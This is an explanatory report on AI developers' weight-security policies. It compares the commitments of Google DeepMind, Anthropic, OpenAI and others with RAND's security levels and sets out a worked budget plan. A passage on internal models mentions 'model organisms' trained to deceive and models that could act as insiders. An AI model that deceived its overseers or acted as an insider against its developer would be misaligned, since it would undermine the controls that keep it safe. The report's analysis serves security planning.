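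Most of the table comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in December 2025 and found that eleven cover the security of weights. Google DeepMind has since updated its policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the version METR quoted. The last column also uses *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay about security at the leading companies.

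| Developer and date of the text | Target | Attackers left out | Claim about present security | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | SL2+, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model | States, below SL4 | May often exceed the recommended level | None by name |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | ASL-3 or better for itself, roughly SL4 for the whole industry | Under ASL-3, states that target the company and sophisticated insiders | ASL-3 measures in place | Some SL4 measures |
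| OpenAI, as quoted in December 2025 | Six groups of security practices, with more for the most dangerous models | Not stated | Stronger controls for GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Perhaps some SL4 measures |
| Microsoft, as quoted in December 2025 | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders, with more for the most dangerous models | States, except perhaps at the highest risk level | Baseline protection for models under closer assessment | None by name |
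| xAI, as quoted in December 2025 | Protection against motivated non-state attackers | States | Already met | None by name |
| Meta, as quoted in December 2025 | Access for a small group, and protection against hacking | Not stated | None | None by name |
| Amazon, as quoted in December 2025 | Unspecified measures against unauthorised access | Not stated | Encryption, physical security keys and isolated networks | None by name |
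| Leading developers as a group | | | | Thiergart, May 2025: mostly SL2 to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, 2026: broadly SL3 |

None of these companies claims in these documents to have reached a numbered RAND level.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added protection, and recommends a security level for each.

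| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources do severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it as an OC3 group could |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | Automated defences may limit the harm, so a higher level isn't worth the cost to innovation |
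| Manipulate people in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | SL3 | The speed-up comes from whole systems, so the weights alone are worth less |
| Automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | SL4 | A thief could quickly build much more powerful models, which justifies substantial costs |

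Google DeepMind created SL2+ itself. The level starts from SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, roughly the attackers in RAND's definition of SL3. The previous version of the framework recommended only SL2 for the same three capabilities. Google DeepMind says the added measures "may include" background checks, round-the-clock incident response, and a team dedicated to insider risk, so an outsider can't assume that any particular one is in place.

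The reasoning about weapons doesn't account for cases where the thief and the eventual user are different people. A criminal gang could steal the weights and sell them to someone who could never have broken in, or an insider could post them online. SL2+ is meant to address both kinds of thief, so the recommended level may be sound despite this gap in the argument.

Google DeepMind presents all of these levels as recommendations for the whole industry. It can continue with a model that falls short of the recommended level if it judges the security adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models no better. If every developer used that test, each could justify weak security by pointing to the others. In the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the new security level but finds that the framework still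 relies on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

### Anthropic's own plan and its advice to the industry

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The company then rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

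| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to make new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
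| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security research, and close monitoring of its own AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4 |

The middle row concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic thinks a model in this row probably needs about SL4 security if the industry is to keep the risk low, but on its own it promises only security at least as strong as ASL-3.

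ASL-3 is much narrower than SL4. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, ASL-3 covers attackers including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but it covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted methods. It would not cover a foreign agency that developed a new attack specifically for Anthropic.

Anthropic has also narrowed the standard. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the policy at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It called this a minor revision, but made it in the same month that it introduced its ASL-3 measures. Anthropic may have lowered the standard to one it could meet, or it may have looked more closely at what its controls would stop and chosen to state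 their limits. Either way, "we meet ASL-3" was a weaker claim at the end of May 2025 than it would have been at the start.

Anthropic sets out its plans for stronger security in a public roadmap, which it describes as goals and "not hard commitments". Its main security goal is to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic itself says missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on it. The penalty is therefore mainly to its reputation. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy, but the reviewers check procedures, not whether the security works.

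### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. For High models, the policy that METR quotes requires practices such as access management, several layers of defence, and audits, but it doesn't specify which attackers these should stop. For Critical models, the policy requires additional safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, but it expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level.

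In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule this out for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal Astra work that didn't meet its strengthened controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then called Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

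The pause is some of the better evidence that a company's security policy affects what it does, because OpenAI gave up working time on its most important model. It is weak evidence of the security level OpenAI reached, since "strengthened" doesn't specify which attackers the security could stop. OpenAI's policy also allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones, provided OpenAI says so publicly and remains more protective than that competitor.

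### Targets that don't use the RAND levels

Microsoft doesn't cite a RAND level in the passages METR quotes, but it aims to protect high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is close to the definition of SL3. For critical-risk models, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave. These resemble SL4 controls, although Microsoft says such practices need more work and investment first.

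xAI's statement is unusual because it is a claim and names an attacker. xAI says its security is "sufficient to prevent" a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Taken literally, this covers a well-funded criminal gang, so it would meet much of the definition of SL3. It doesn't mention insiders or describe how anyone tested it. A reader therefore can't tell whether xAI means a gang with a million dollars or a lone hacker.

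Meta would limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and prevent theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A control that costs too much would fall outside this target, even if it were the only way to stop a likely attacker. Amazon describes its existing controls in more detail but, in the passages METR quotes, doesn't specify which attackers they should stop.

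The same level number can mean different things. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has its own levels from 1 to 4, and its level 2 should make theft highly unlikely even by state-sponsored organisations, far more than RAND expects of SL2. Magic, an American company that develops coding models, cites RAND's report and wants to stop non-state attackers and "eventually" states, but gives no date.

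### What the EU code and California's law require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure, so that the risks from theft and unauthorised access are acceptable. Signatories must set a security goal that states which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This is similar to RAND's approach, though the commitment, as METR quotes it, doesn't name a RAND level.

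An earlier draft of the code may have been more specific. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template that developers can adapt, appears to follow the third draft and requires at least RAND's SL3 goal. Replacing a fixed minimum with a goal that each company defines lets companies match their security to the model but makes their goals harder to compare.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from modification or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. The law doesn't set a security level or specify how capable an attacker the developer must stop.

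The duty to comply could make a voluntary target legally binding if a company wrote "we will meet SL3" into its framework. This gives cautious companies a reason to prefer vaguer wording, such as "we will apply appropriate security", which promises very little. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their obligations under SB 53 and the EU rules. Finding out what the law holds either company to therefore requires reading those documents as well as its main safety policy.

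### What outsiders think

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and "getting solidly to SL3". She thought a few advanced ones might have begun some SL4 work, while others were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and "not publicly stated anywhere". Her industry contacts make it more credible than most estimates, but listeners had no way to check it, and she didn't say which company was at which level.

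About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* described the leading companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It supports this with only a few details, two of them from Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. Anthropic allows only approved software to run, which is an SL4 control. It also limits outgoing data, but it enforces the limit through its network, and SL4 would require hardware enforcement. The essay gives some evidence that OpenAI may be taking similar steps, but less detail is public.

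If both estimates are right, the industry moved from somewhere below SL3 to about SL3 in a year. That is plausible, but two people's judgements can easily differ by that much even if nothing changed. Neither person published a control-by-control assessment. A list of a company's best controls is of little help in estimating its level, because the weakest route determines the level it attains.

The same essay describes several recent lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026, a misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview before its planned announcement. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched its limited release.

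The essay doesn't report that anyone copied weights in these incidents, but the contractor case is relevant to SL3's rule on suppliers. The leaks of information and source code are weaker evidence, since a company may protect a website much less carefully than its weights. They also don't show that Anthropic is less secure than its competitors, whose lapses may be less public.

### Why an outsider can seldom verify a level

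Almost all the evidence that would confirm a developer's security level is inside the company. Outsiders usually have only public documents, and companies remove sensitive details from those.

The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that a developer's security is good. Suppose a company with poor security has a 10 percent chance each year of a theft that becomes public, and a company with excellent security has a 1 percent chance. If a developer is initially judged equally likely to be either kind, a year without a known theft raises the probability that its security is excellent from 50 percent to only about 52 percent.

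It is easier to show that a claimed security level is too high than to confirm that it is right. For example, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers, so meeting ASL-3 would not by itself meet RAND's definition of SL3. A company has little reason to invent a weakness, so such an admission deserves more trust than a general statement that its security is strong. But the admission describes only the standard, and the company may have controls that go beyond it or may have added some since.

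Competitors have the same difficulty. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only if it can be confident that other developers are also following its industry-wide recommendations, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know. Developers will find it hard to agree to improve their security together if they can't prove to each other how secure they are.

### Whether the plans are credible

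Developers justify withholding details of their security plans partly by saying that the details would help attackers. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap to avoid revealing too much about its current protections. This is reasonable for server locations or alarm designs, but less convincing for a target level or a list of excluded attackers, which would add little to what a thief could already learn from the company's existing policy. Anthropic also shares the full roadmap with every full-time employee, so secrecy is a weak reason to keep it from a few outside reviewers.

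Another defence is that RAND lets developers choose different controls, as Google DeepMind does when it follows RAND's goals but not its benchmarks. A developer that does this still has to provide other evidence that it can stop the attackers in question, because otherwise "aligned with SL3" could describe almost any serious security programme.

The most substantial argument against a company adopting strong security alone is that it slows research, so the company may fall behind competitors that don't adopt it. Anthropic believes that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

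How much this argument justifies depends on whether several companies have similar models. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and each has an independent 20 percent chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one of the models is stolen in a given year is then about 49 percent.

| Who improves | Each improved developer's risk | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
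|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 49% |
| One developer | 5% | 39% |
| All three | 5% | 14% |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both argue that one company's effort achieves much less than a joint one. But if one developer's model is far ahead of the others, a thief can't get the same capabilities elsewhere. That developer would reduce the risk that they are stolen from 20 to 5 percent by improving its security, even if no one else did. The argument from cost is therefore weakest for the leading company, and weakens as its lead grows.

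Critics also argue that capabilities are advancing faster than security, and Anthropic's own dates give this some support. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends roughly SL4 security for the industry once systems can do this. Its main security goal is due in July 2027, and achieving a strong majority of that list might still leave it short of SL4. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time it has such systems, but if they arrive in January, it could be using them for about six months before the security work is due.

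A developer has to start building its security before it has a dangerous model, because new data centres, hardware and screening programmes take a long time. In May 2025, Thiergart thought the industry needed to make the infrastructure changes for SL5 within one to two years and was "probably about three years late". None of the companies in the table is aiming for SL5. The lack of SL5 security matters most to people who expect AI to speed up AI research dramatically, because a state that stole a model capable of this could catch up at once, leaving the developer less time for safety.

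Developers can argue that proportionate security means not paying for SL5 before a model requires it, and that better AI may soon make some security work cheaper. This justifies postponing a code review that an AI model could do next year, but not a building, because construction has a long lead time. A credible plan would identify the work with the longest lead times, include dates for it, and set out what the company will do if the model is ready before the security work is finished. Anthropic's roadmap partly covers the first two, and OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is a practical example of the third.

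### Models used only inside the company

A developer's most capable model may be one that it hasn't released, though public debate tends to focus on the models that customers can use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* distinguishes several kinds of unreleased models and argues that companies should start with them when they strengthen their security.

- Models built for the company's own work, such as AI research or monitoring other models.
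- "Helpful-only" models, which will answer dangerous requests because developers need to test what a model can do without its safeguards.
- "Model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem.
- Models with extra capabilities or fewer restrictions in a sensitive field. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Cyber, for instance, for additional hacking skills, and gives vetted defenders access to it.

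Some of these models can also access the systems that train other models. An attacker who took over such a model could do damage without copying any weights, and the model itself could act as an insider.

The essay proposes that companies list all their internal models, automatically screen them for risk, and give the riskier ones security that would stop an OC4 attacker. A company could then try out SL4 controls on a few systems before extending them to everyone.

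The case for protecting an internal model is strongest when the model is more capable than anything on the market, since a thief would gain something unavailable elsewhere. It is weaker for a helpful-only version of a public model. Someone who stole the public version's weights could remove many of its safeguards, so stealing the internal version would mostly save them some work. But helpful-only versions often sit on research systems where many people need access, and a thief will take whichever copy is easier to reach, so they need at least the same protection as the public model.

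Customers don't need access to internal models, so a developer can limit outgoing data much more tightly than it could for a public service. But the developer's own researchers may depend on these models all day, and they are the people most likely to resist an isolated network.

Current policies cover internal models unevenly. OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies during development, but an internal model could be riskier than the public one and still fall below Critical. A special-purpose version might also never go through the tests that would show it was Critical.

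Google DeepMind applies its recommended security levels to further development as well as release. However, it requires a full capability assessment only before a model's first external deployment, and assesses other versions "as appropriate". A model could therefore be used internally for some time before anyone determined that it needed SL3 or SL4.

Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. Its regular risk reports must also include any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. Outsiders learn from these publications that a more dangerous model exists, but the reporting rules don't require Anthropic to have stronger security in place before its staff start using it.

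## From a list of gaps to a spending plan

An assessment usually reveals more gaps than a developer can afford to close at once. To turn the list into a plan, the developer has to decide which level it needs, by when, and which projects to fund first.

### Choosing a target and a date

The target level should depend on what the model can do and who would want to steal it, which is roughly how several leading companies set theirs. The developer has to reach that level by the time training produces weights worth stealing. Planning to reach SL3 by the release date, for example, could be too late, because a checkpoint saved near the end of training may be almost as capable as the finished model.

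The developer can then set aside the gaps that don't leave a route to the weights open, such as a missing paper shredder in an office that prints nothing sensitive. It can compare the remaining projects on five points:

- Routes closed: how many ways of reaching the weights the project blocks, and for which attackers.
- Dependence: whether the project works before other projects are finished.
- Lead time: how long it takes from the decision to a working control.
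- Cost: the purchase price and the yearly cost of running it.
- Lost research time: how much it slows the people who work with the model.

The value of closing one route also depends on which others are still open. Suppose a stray copy gives thieves a 40 percent chance of getting the weights this year, and a dishonest employee with server access creates an independent 10 percent chance. The total risk is 46 percent. Dealing with the employee first lowers the risk by only 6 percentage points. Removing the stray copy first lowers it by 36 points, and dealing with the employee then removes the remaining 10 points instead of 6.

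### Finishing one level before paying for the next

That example supports RAND's general advice to put mature and effective versions of one level's controls in place before investing in the next level. RAND gives this advice because cost and effort rise significantly from level to level. It also says that many other controls require first bringing all copies of the weights into a few controlled systems, which is an SL2 task. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that good basic infrastructure makes a security team more effective at everything else.

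Few published prices are available to test the claim about cost. RAND doesn't price its levels, and the SL5 Standard contains no cost figures. Sella Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions" in funding, but gives no breakdown. RAND's staffing figures give the claim some indirect support. The security team grows from 24 people at SL3 to about 100 at SL4. If each person costs $300,000 a year, the annual staffing cost rises from $7.2 million to about $30 million, even though SL3 and SL4 add almost the same number of controls.

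Individual controls don't always follow this pattern. SL4 includes a 24-hour wait before changes to interface code take effect, but a developer with an interface could probably set this up in a few days. Delaying it until the last SL3 control is finished would make little sense.

Only some controls depend on others being in place first. Software can't detect an unusual read of the weights if the server doesn't log reads. But background checks don't depend on disk encryption, and builders can work on a data centre while the developer is still issuing security keys to staff.

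RAND allows an exception for developers that need to reach several levels within a few years. They may have to start slow work for a higher level before they finish a lower one. Suppose a developer needs 18 months to finish SL3 and 30 months to move into a data centre that could meet SL4. Doing one after the other would take 48 months. If it needs SL4 in 42 months, it has to start the move by month 12, while its SL3 work is still under way.

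| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The higher control needs a lower one in order to work | Finish the lower one first |
| The same few people would have to do both | Finish the lower level first |
| The higher control is cheap and closes a route that is open now | Do it now |
| The higher control would be late if it waited for the lower level | Start it in parallel |
| It would be late, but the developer may never need it | Pay for the design and reserve the space, and delay construction |

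Starting early is also risky, because requirements may change before the work is finished. The programme of a July workshop at NIST (2026) listed a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard", so developers may soon have something more formal than the 2024 benchmark. A company about to spend millions on SL3 should find out what that standard contains before it signs long contracts.

### Why storage and interfaces often come before advanced monitoring

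A developer with money for one large project should usually put central storage for the weights and a permitted interface ahead of software that detects unusual behaviour.

An interface protects only the copies of the weights behind it, and monitoring covers only the machines connected to it. Checkpoints make full coverage harder because they add copies. A 90-day run that saves a checkpoint every day and deletes none leaves 90. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes checkpoints as both the way to recover a long training run and a portable copy of the model, and finds that existing standards don't adequately cover access to them. Moving the few checkpoints that researchers need into central storage and deleting the rest makes every later control cheaper to apply.

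The interface then leaves staff with less to watch. In the earlier monitoring example, it would cut the time spent on false alarms from 175 hours a week to 17.5. At $300,000 a year for each full-time reviewer, the annual cost would fall from about $1.3 million to $131,000.

An interface with a strict output limit also slows copying from hours to years, so even a weekly review could catch a theft in time. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires hardware that caps the data leaving the protected area, so that a thief couldn't get the weights out in a useful time even if nobody noticed the attempt. The cap only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. To save capacity, the SL5 Task Force suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, or combining experimental results inside the protected area.

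Advanced monitoring techniques from ordinary corporate networks, by contrast, may be infeasible at the data rates AI systems need, the Foundation for American Innovation warns.

Some monitoring should still come first. An alarm on the total data leaving the weight servers might take a week to set up, while an interface might take months. Without the alarm, the developer would have little chance of noticing a large transfer during those months.

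### What the SL5 Standard wants developers to start now

The SL5 Task Force's first draft, dated March 2026, is the most detailed public example of work that has to start early. The Task Force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so it limited the draft to what companies can't add on short notice: facilities, hardware and organisational capabilities, including a screened workforce. Later versions will cover more ordinary controls.

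| Area | What the draft requires | Why it takes so long |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | A continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling, normally without windows, and shielding against leaking radio signals | Builders should include as much of the shielding as practicable from the start |
| AI chips | Chips that can stop the server from reading their memory, encrypt the links between them and resist tampering | Security features take years to develop, and the maker must include them before it finalises the design |
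| Staff | Five tiers of screening, with the highest for anyone who enters a secure area unescorted | The company has to build its own vetting system and may need the government's help |
| Network | Each protected area stays within one building, and large transfers between areas travel on encrypted drives | The rule may make training across several sites infeasible, so it affects where a company builds |

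The Task Force wants developers to be able to start operating at SL5 within six months of deciding to, so they would not have to do so as soon as this work is done. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, gives a range of three to six months. Either period is far too short to construct a building or design a chip, so a company would already need the facilities, equipment and screened staff when it decided.

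Staffing is easy to underestimate. The draft requires at least two authorised people in a secure area at all times. If the area operates around the clock, that takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs, not counting holiday cover. The company also has to check these people again every 13 months. A developer that starts recruiting only when the building opens may be unable to use the secure area until it has enough authorised staff.

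Chips are a different problem because the developer doesn't make most of them. The Task Force advises companies to tell chipmakers what they need while the chips are still being designed. A company with 300 staff probably has little influence over NVIDIA, so it would have to join with others or follow a larger customer's lead. Alternatively, it could run only programs that specialists have verified can't leak data. This avoids waiting for the chipmaker but may be harder to do.

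IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, independently concludes that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than changing a finished one, and is sometimes the only option. This matters because companies are building so quickly. A developer that signs a long lease on an ordinary data centre may limit the security level it can reach until the lease ends.

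The draft is much more useful for planning the order of the work than for estimating its cost. It doesn't set the exact limit on outgoing data, and the Task Force doesn't know whether suitable chips will be available in time or whether private companies can screen people well enough without government powers. A developer could reasonably pay for designs and early talks with suppliers now, then wait for answers before ordering everything.

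Prototypes may provide some of those answers. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* suggests a more limited facility that only runs finished models. RAND says companies could build one today with proven technology, though it would have few connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. Such a facility would suit a government agency or a pilot project much better than a research team that changes its code every day.

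### Nevo's proposal for a national effort

Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, doubts that companies will pay for enough security themselves, because they compete with each other and suffer only part of the harm when someone steals or tampers with a model. He therefore proposes that the American government lead the work. IFP, the policy institute that published his essay, gives the timeline as two to three years.

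His plan covers hardware, software, staff, facilities and shared security operations. The government would help companies use its anti-tamper technology and develop a faster way to screen staff. Government specialists would attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and employees' credentials.

For facilities, Nevo wants a feasibility study, then small pilot sites, and only then full-scale construction. The pilots would run models but not train large new ones. In an emergency, they could also house a model that turned out to be more dangerous than its developer expected. The government would own the full-scale sites and run them with private partners, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

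Tens of billions of dollars is far beyond most developers' budgets, but less extreme next to the industry's other spending. IAPS says American companies were already planning to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly in AI data centres. Building in stages would also limit the loss if the designs didn't work.

A developer should budget for its own long-lead work because the proposal doesn't guarantee government funding. It could still postpone spending that would duplicate a likely public project, provided it can meet its target date without that project.

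### The cost in lost research time

AI Lab Watch, a newsletter about AI companies' safety practices, argues that SL5 would be a heavy burden, mainly because it would slow development, so companies would have to adopt it together. The sceptic in the online debate mentioned earlier doubted that companies would ever adopt it.

Nevo answers that preparing for SL5 is different from operating under it. A company can build the tools and leave them switched off until it has a model that requires them, and he says this doesn't in itself slow AI progress. He is mostly right about researchers' daily work, but the preparation still takes money and skilled engineers from other projects. A company that never practises with the restrictions may also not learn how much they disrupt its work until an emergency.

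Preparation can be worthwhile even if the company probably won't need it. If preparation costs $20 million, and being unprepared when the need arises would cost $200 million, preparation pays for itself once the chance of needing it exceeds 10 percent. Counting harm to people outside the company would lower that threshold.

The SL5 Task Force has also tried to reduce the burden by letting researchers and AI models try out new code without a full human review, in confined environments on the isolated network but away from the weights. Code must pass testing and be digitally signed before it can run beside the weights, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. The arrangement would help people who mainly need a model's answers, but it would do much less for those who study the weights directly.

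The Task Force expects more of advanced models' value to come from a company's own research and less from serving customers. Isolation would then disrupt less of the company's customer business. But it would also slow research that the company depends on more heavily, so the argument doesn't remove the objection.

A developer can include this cost in its budget like any other. Suppose the invented developer has 40 researchers who cost $400,000 each per year. A restriction that takes up 3 percent of their time costs $480,000 a year, and one that takes up 10 percent costs $1.6 million. These are minimum figures, since a delay to an important model could cost much more than the salaries.

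A small group may also bear most of the burden, which the average wouldn't show. If ten researchers each lose 30 percent of their time because their tools don't work through the interface, the loss is $1.2 million a year. A $500,000 isolated room that cut their loss to 10 percent would save $800,000 a year without loosening the rules for everyone else. The developer could test these guesses by asking a few researchers to work under the restrictions for a month before buying anything.

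Since AI may soon make some security work cheaper, AI Lab Watch suggests starting with work that AI won't speed up much, and with work that will let AI do more of the rest later. A complete software inventory, for instance, would give a future model a list of programs to check. The newsletter presents its views on cost and timing as impressions from conversations with security people. It also says moving to SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive, which is consistent with the Task Force's early start.

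### A plan for the invented developer

The invented developer has nine security staff, rents cloud servers, and attains only SL1 because the weights are on a researcher's laptop. It needs SL2 now, SL3 in 18 months and SL4 in 42 months. The table ranks five possible projects by how much each would protect the weights relative to its cost. All costs and durations are illustrative.

| Rank | Project | Start | Duration | Cost | Attained level afterwards |
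|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the laptop copy | Today | One day to delete it, three weeks to find others | $20,000 | SL1 after the deletion, SL2 after the search |
| 2 | Build a research interface | Month 1 | 4 months | $600,000 | SL2 |
| 3 | Staff the log review | Month 5 | 1 month to set up, then continuous | $200,000 a year | SL2 |
| 4 | Hire 15 people to reach 24 | Month 1 | 12 months | $4.5 million a year at full strength | SL2 |
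| 5 | Order hardware output limits | By month 6 | 30 months, as part of a move to a new data centre | $150,000 for the design, $2 million to install | SL2 |

Deleting the file from the laptop takes a few minutes, but it doesn't raise the rating by itself. Suppose the laptop's automatic backup contains another copy, and the assessor finds that nobody noticed the file because the regular search for stray copies covered servers but not laptops. The SL2 control on stray copies, which had seemed to be met, is then only partly met. The developer reaches SL2 after it deletes the backup copy, extends the search to every laptop and deals with anything else the search finds.

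The research interface comes next because the researcher still needs to study the model while travelling, and without a practical alternative, someone will probably make another copy. Under the earlier assumptions, the interface would save almost $1.2 million in alert review each year and cost $480,000 in lost research time, so it would repay its $600,000 price in about ten months. If researchers lost 10 percent of their time instead of 3, it would cost more each year than it saved, and the developer would have to justify it by the lower risk of theft.

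Log review can wait until month 5 because it takes only about half of a full-time job once the interface is running. The basic alarm on outgoing data should be running well before then.

Hiring ranks below these projects because it doesn't close a route by itself. But it has to begin in month 1, since recruitment takes a year and the staff are needed for the rest of SL3. If money is short, the developer should first hire people who can run the interface and investigate alerts, even if that leaves the headcount below 24 for longer.

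The hardware limits rank last because they mainly serve the later SL4 target, but they still have a deadline. Suppose the cloud contract comes up for renewal in month 6, for three years. If the new contract doesn't give the developer a separate room and the right to install its own equipment, the next opportunity comes in month 42, when SL4 should already be in place. So the developer should pay for the design and negotiate the contract now, even though SL3 is unfinished. It can leave most of the $2 million for installation until later.

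If the new staff arrive evenly over the year, the whole plan costs a little over $3 million in the first year, mostly in salaries. With only $1 million, the developer could remove the laptop copy, build the interface, staff the log review and design the hardware limits for $970,000. It would have to postpone most of the hiring and would probably miss its date for SL3.

Even the full set of projects leaves the attained level at SL2. The remaining work would include moving the weights to dedicated machines, screening staff, securing the buildings, establishing two independent security layers and bringing in an elite outside red team. A board that looks only at the level might conclude that the millions spent after the first three weeks achieved nothing. The profile behind the rating would show that researchers could no longer copy the weights freely and that someone was reviewing their use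 of the weights.

The developer should book the red team for about month 13, although SL3 isn't due until month 18. If the testers get through one of the two layers, the developer will have five months to repair and retest it.
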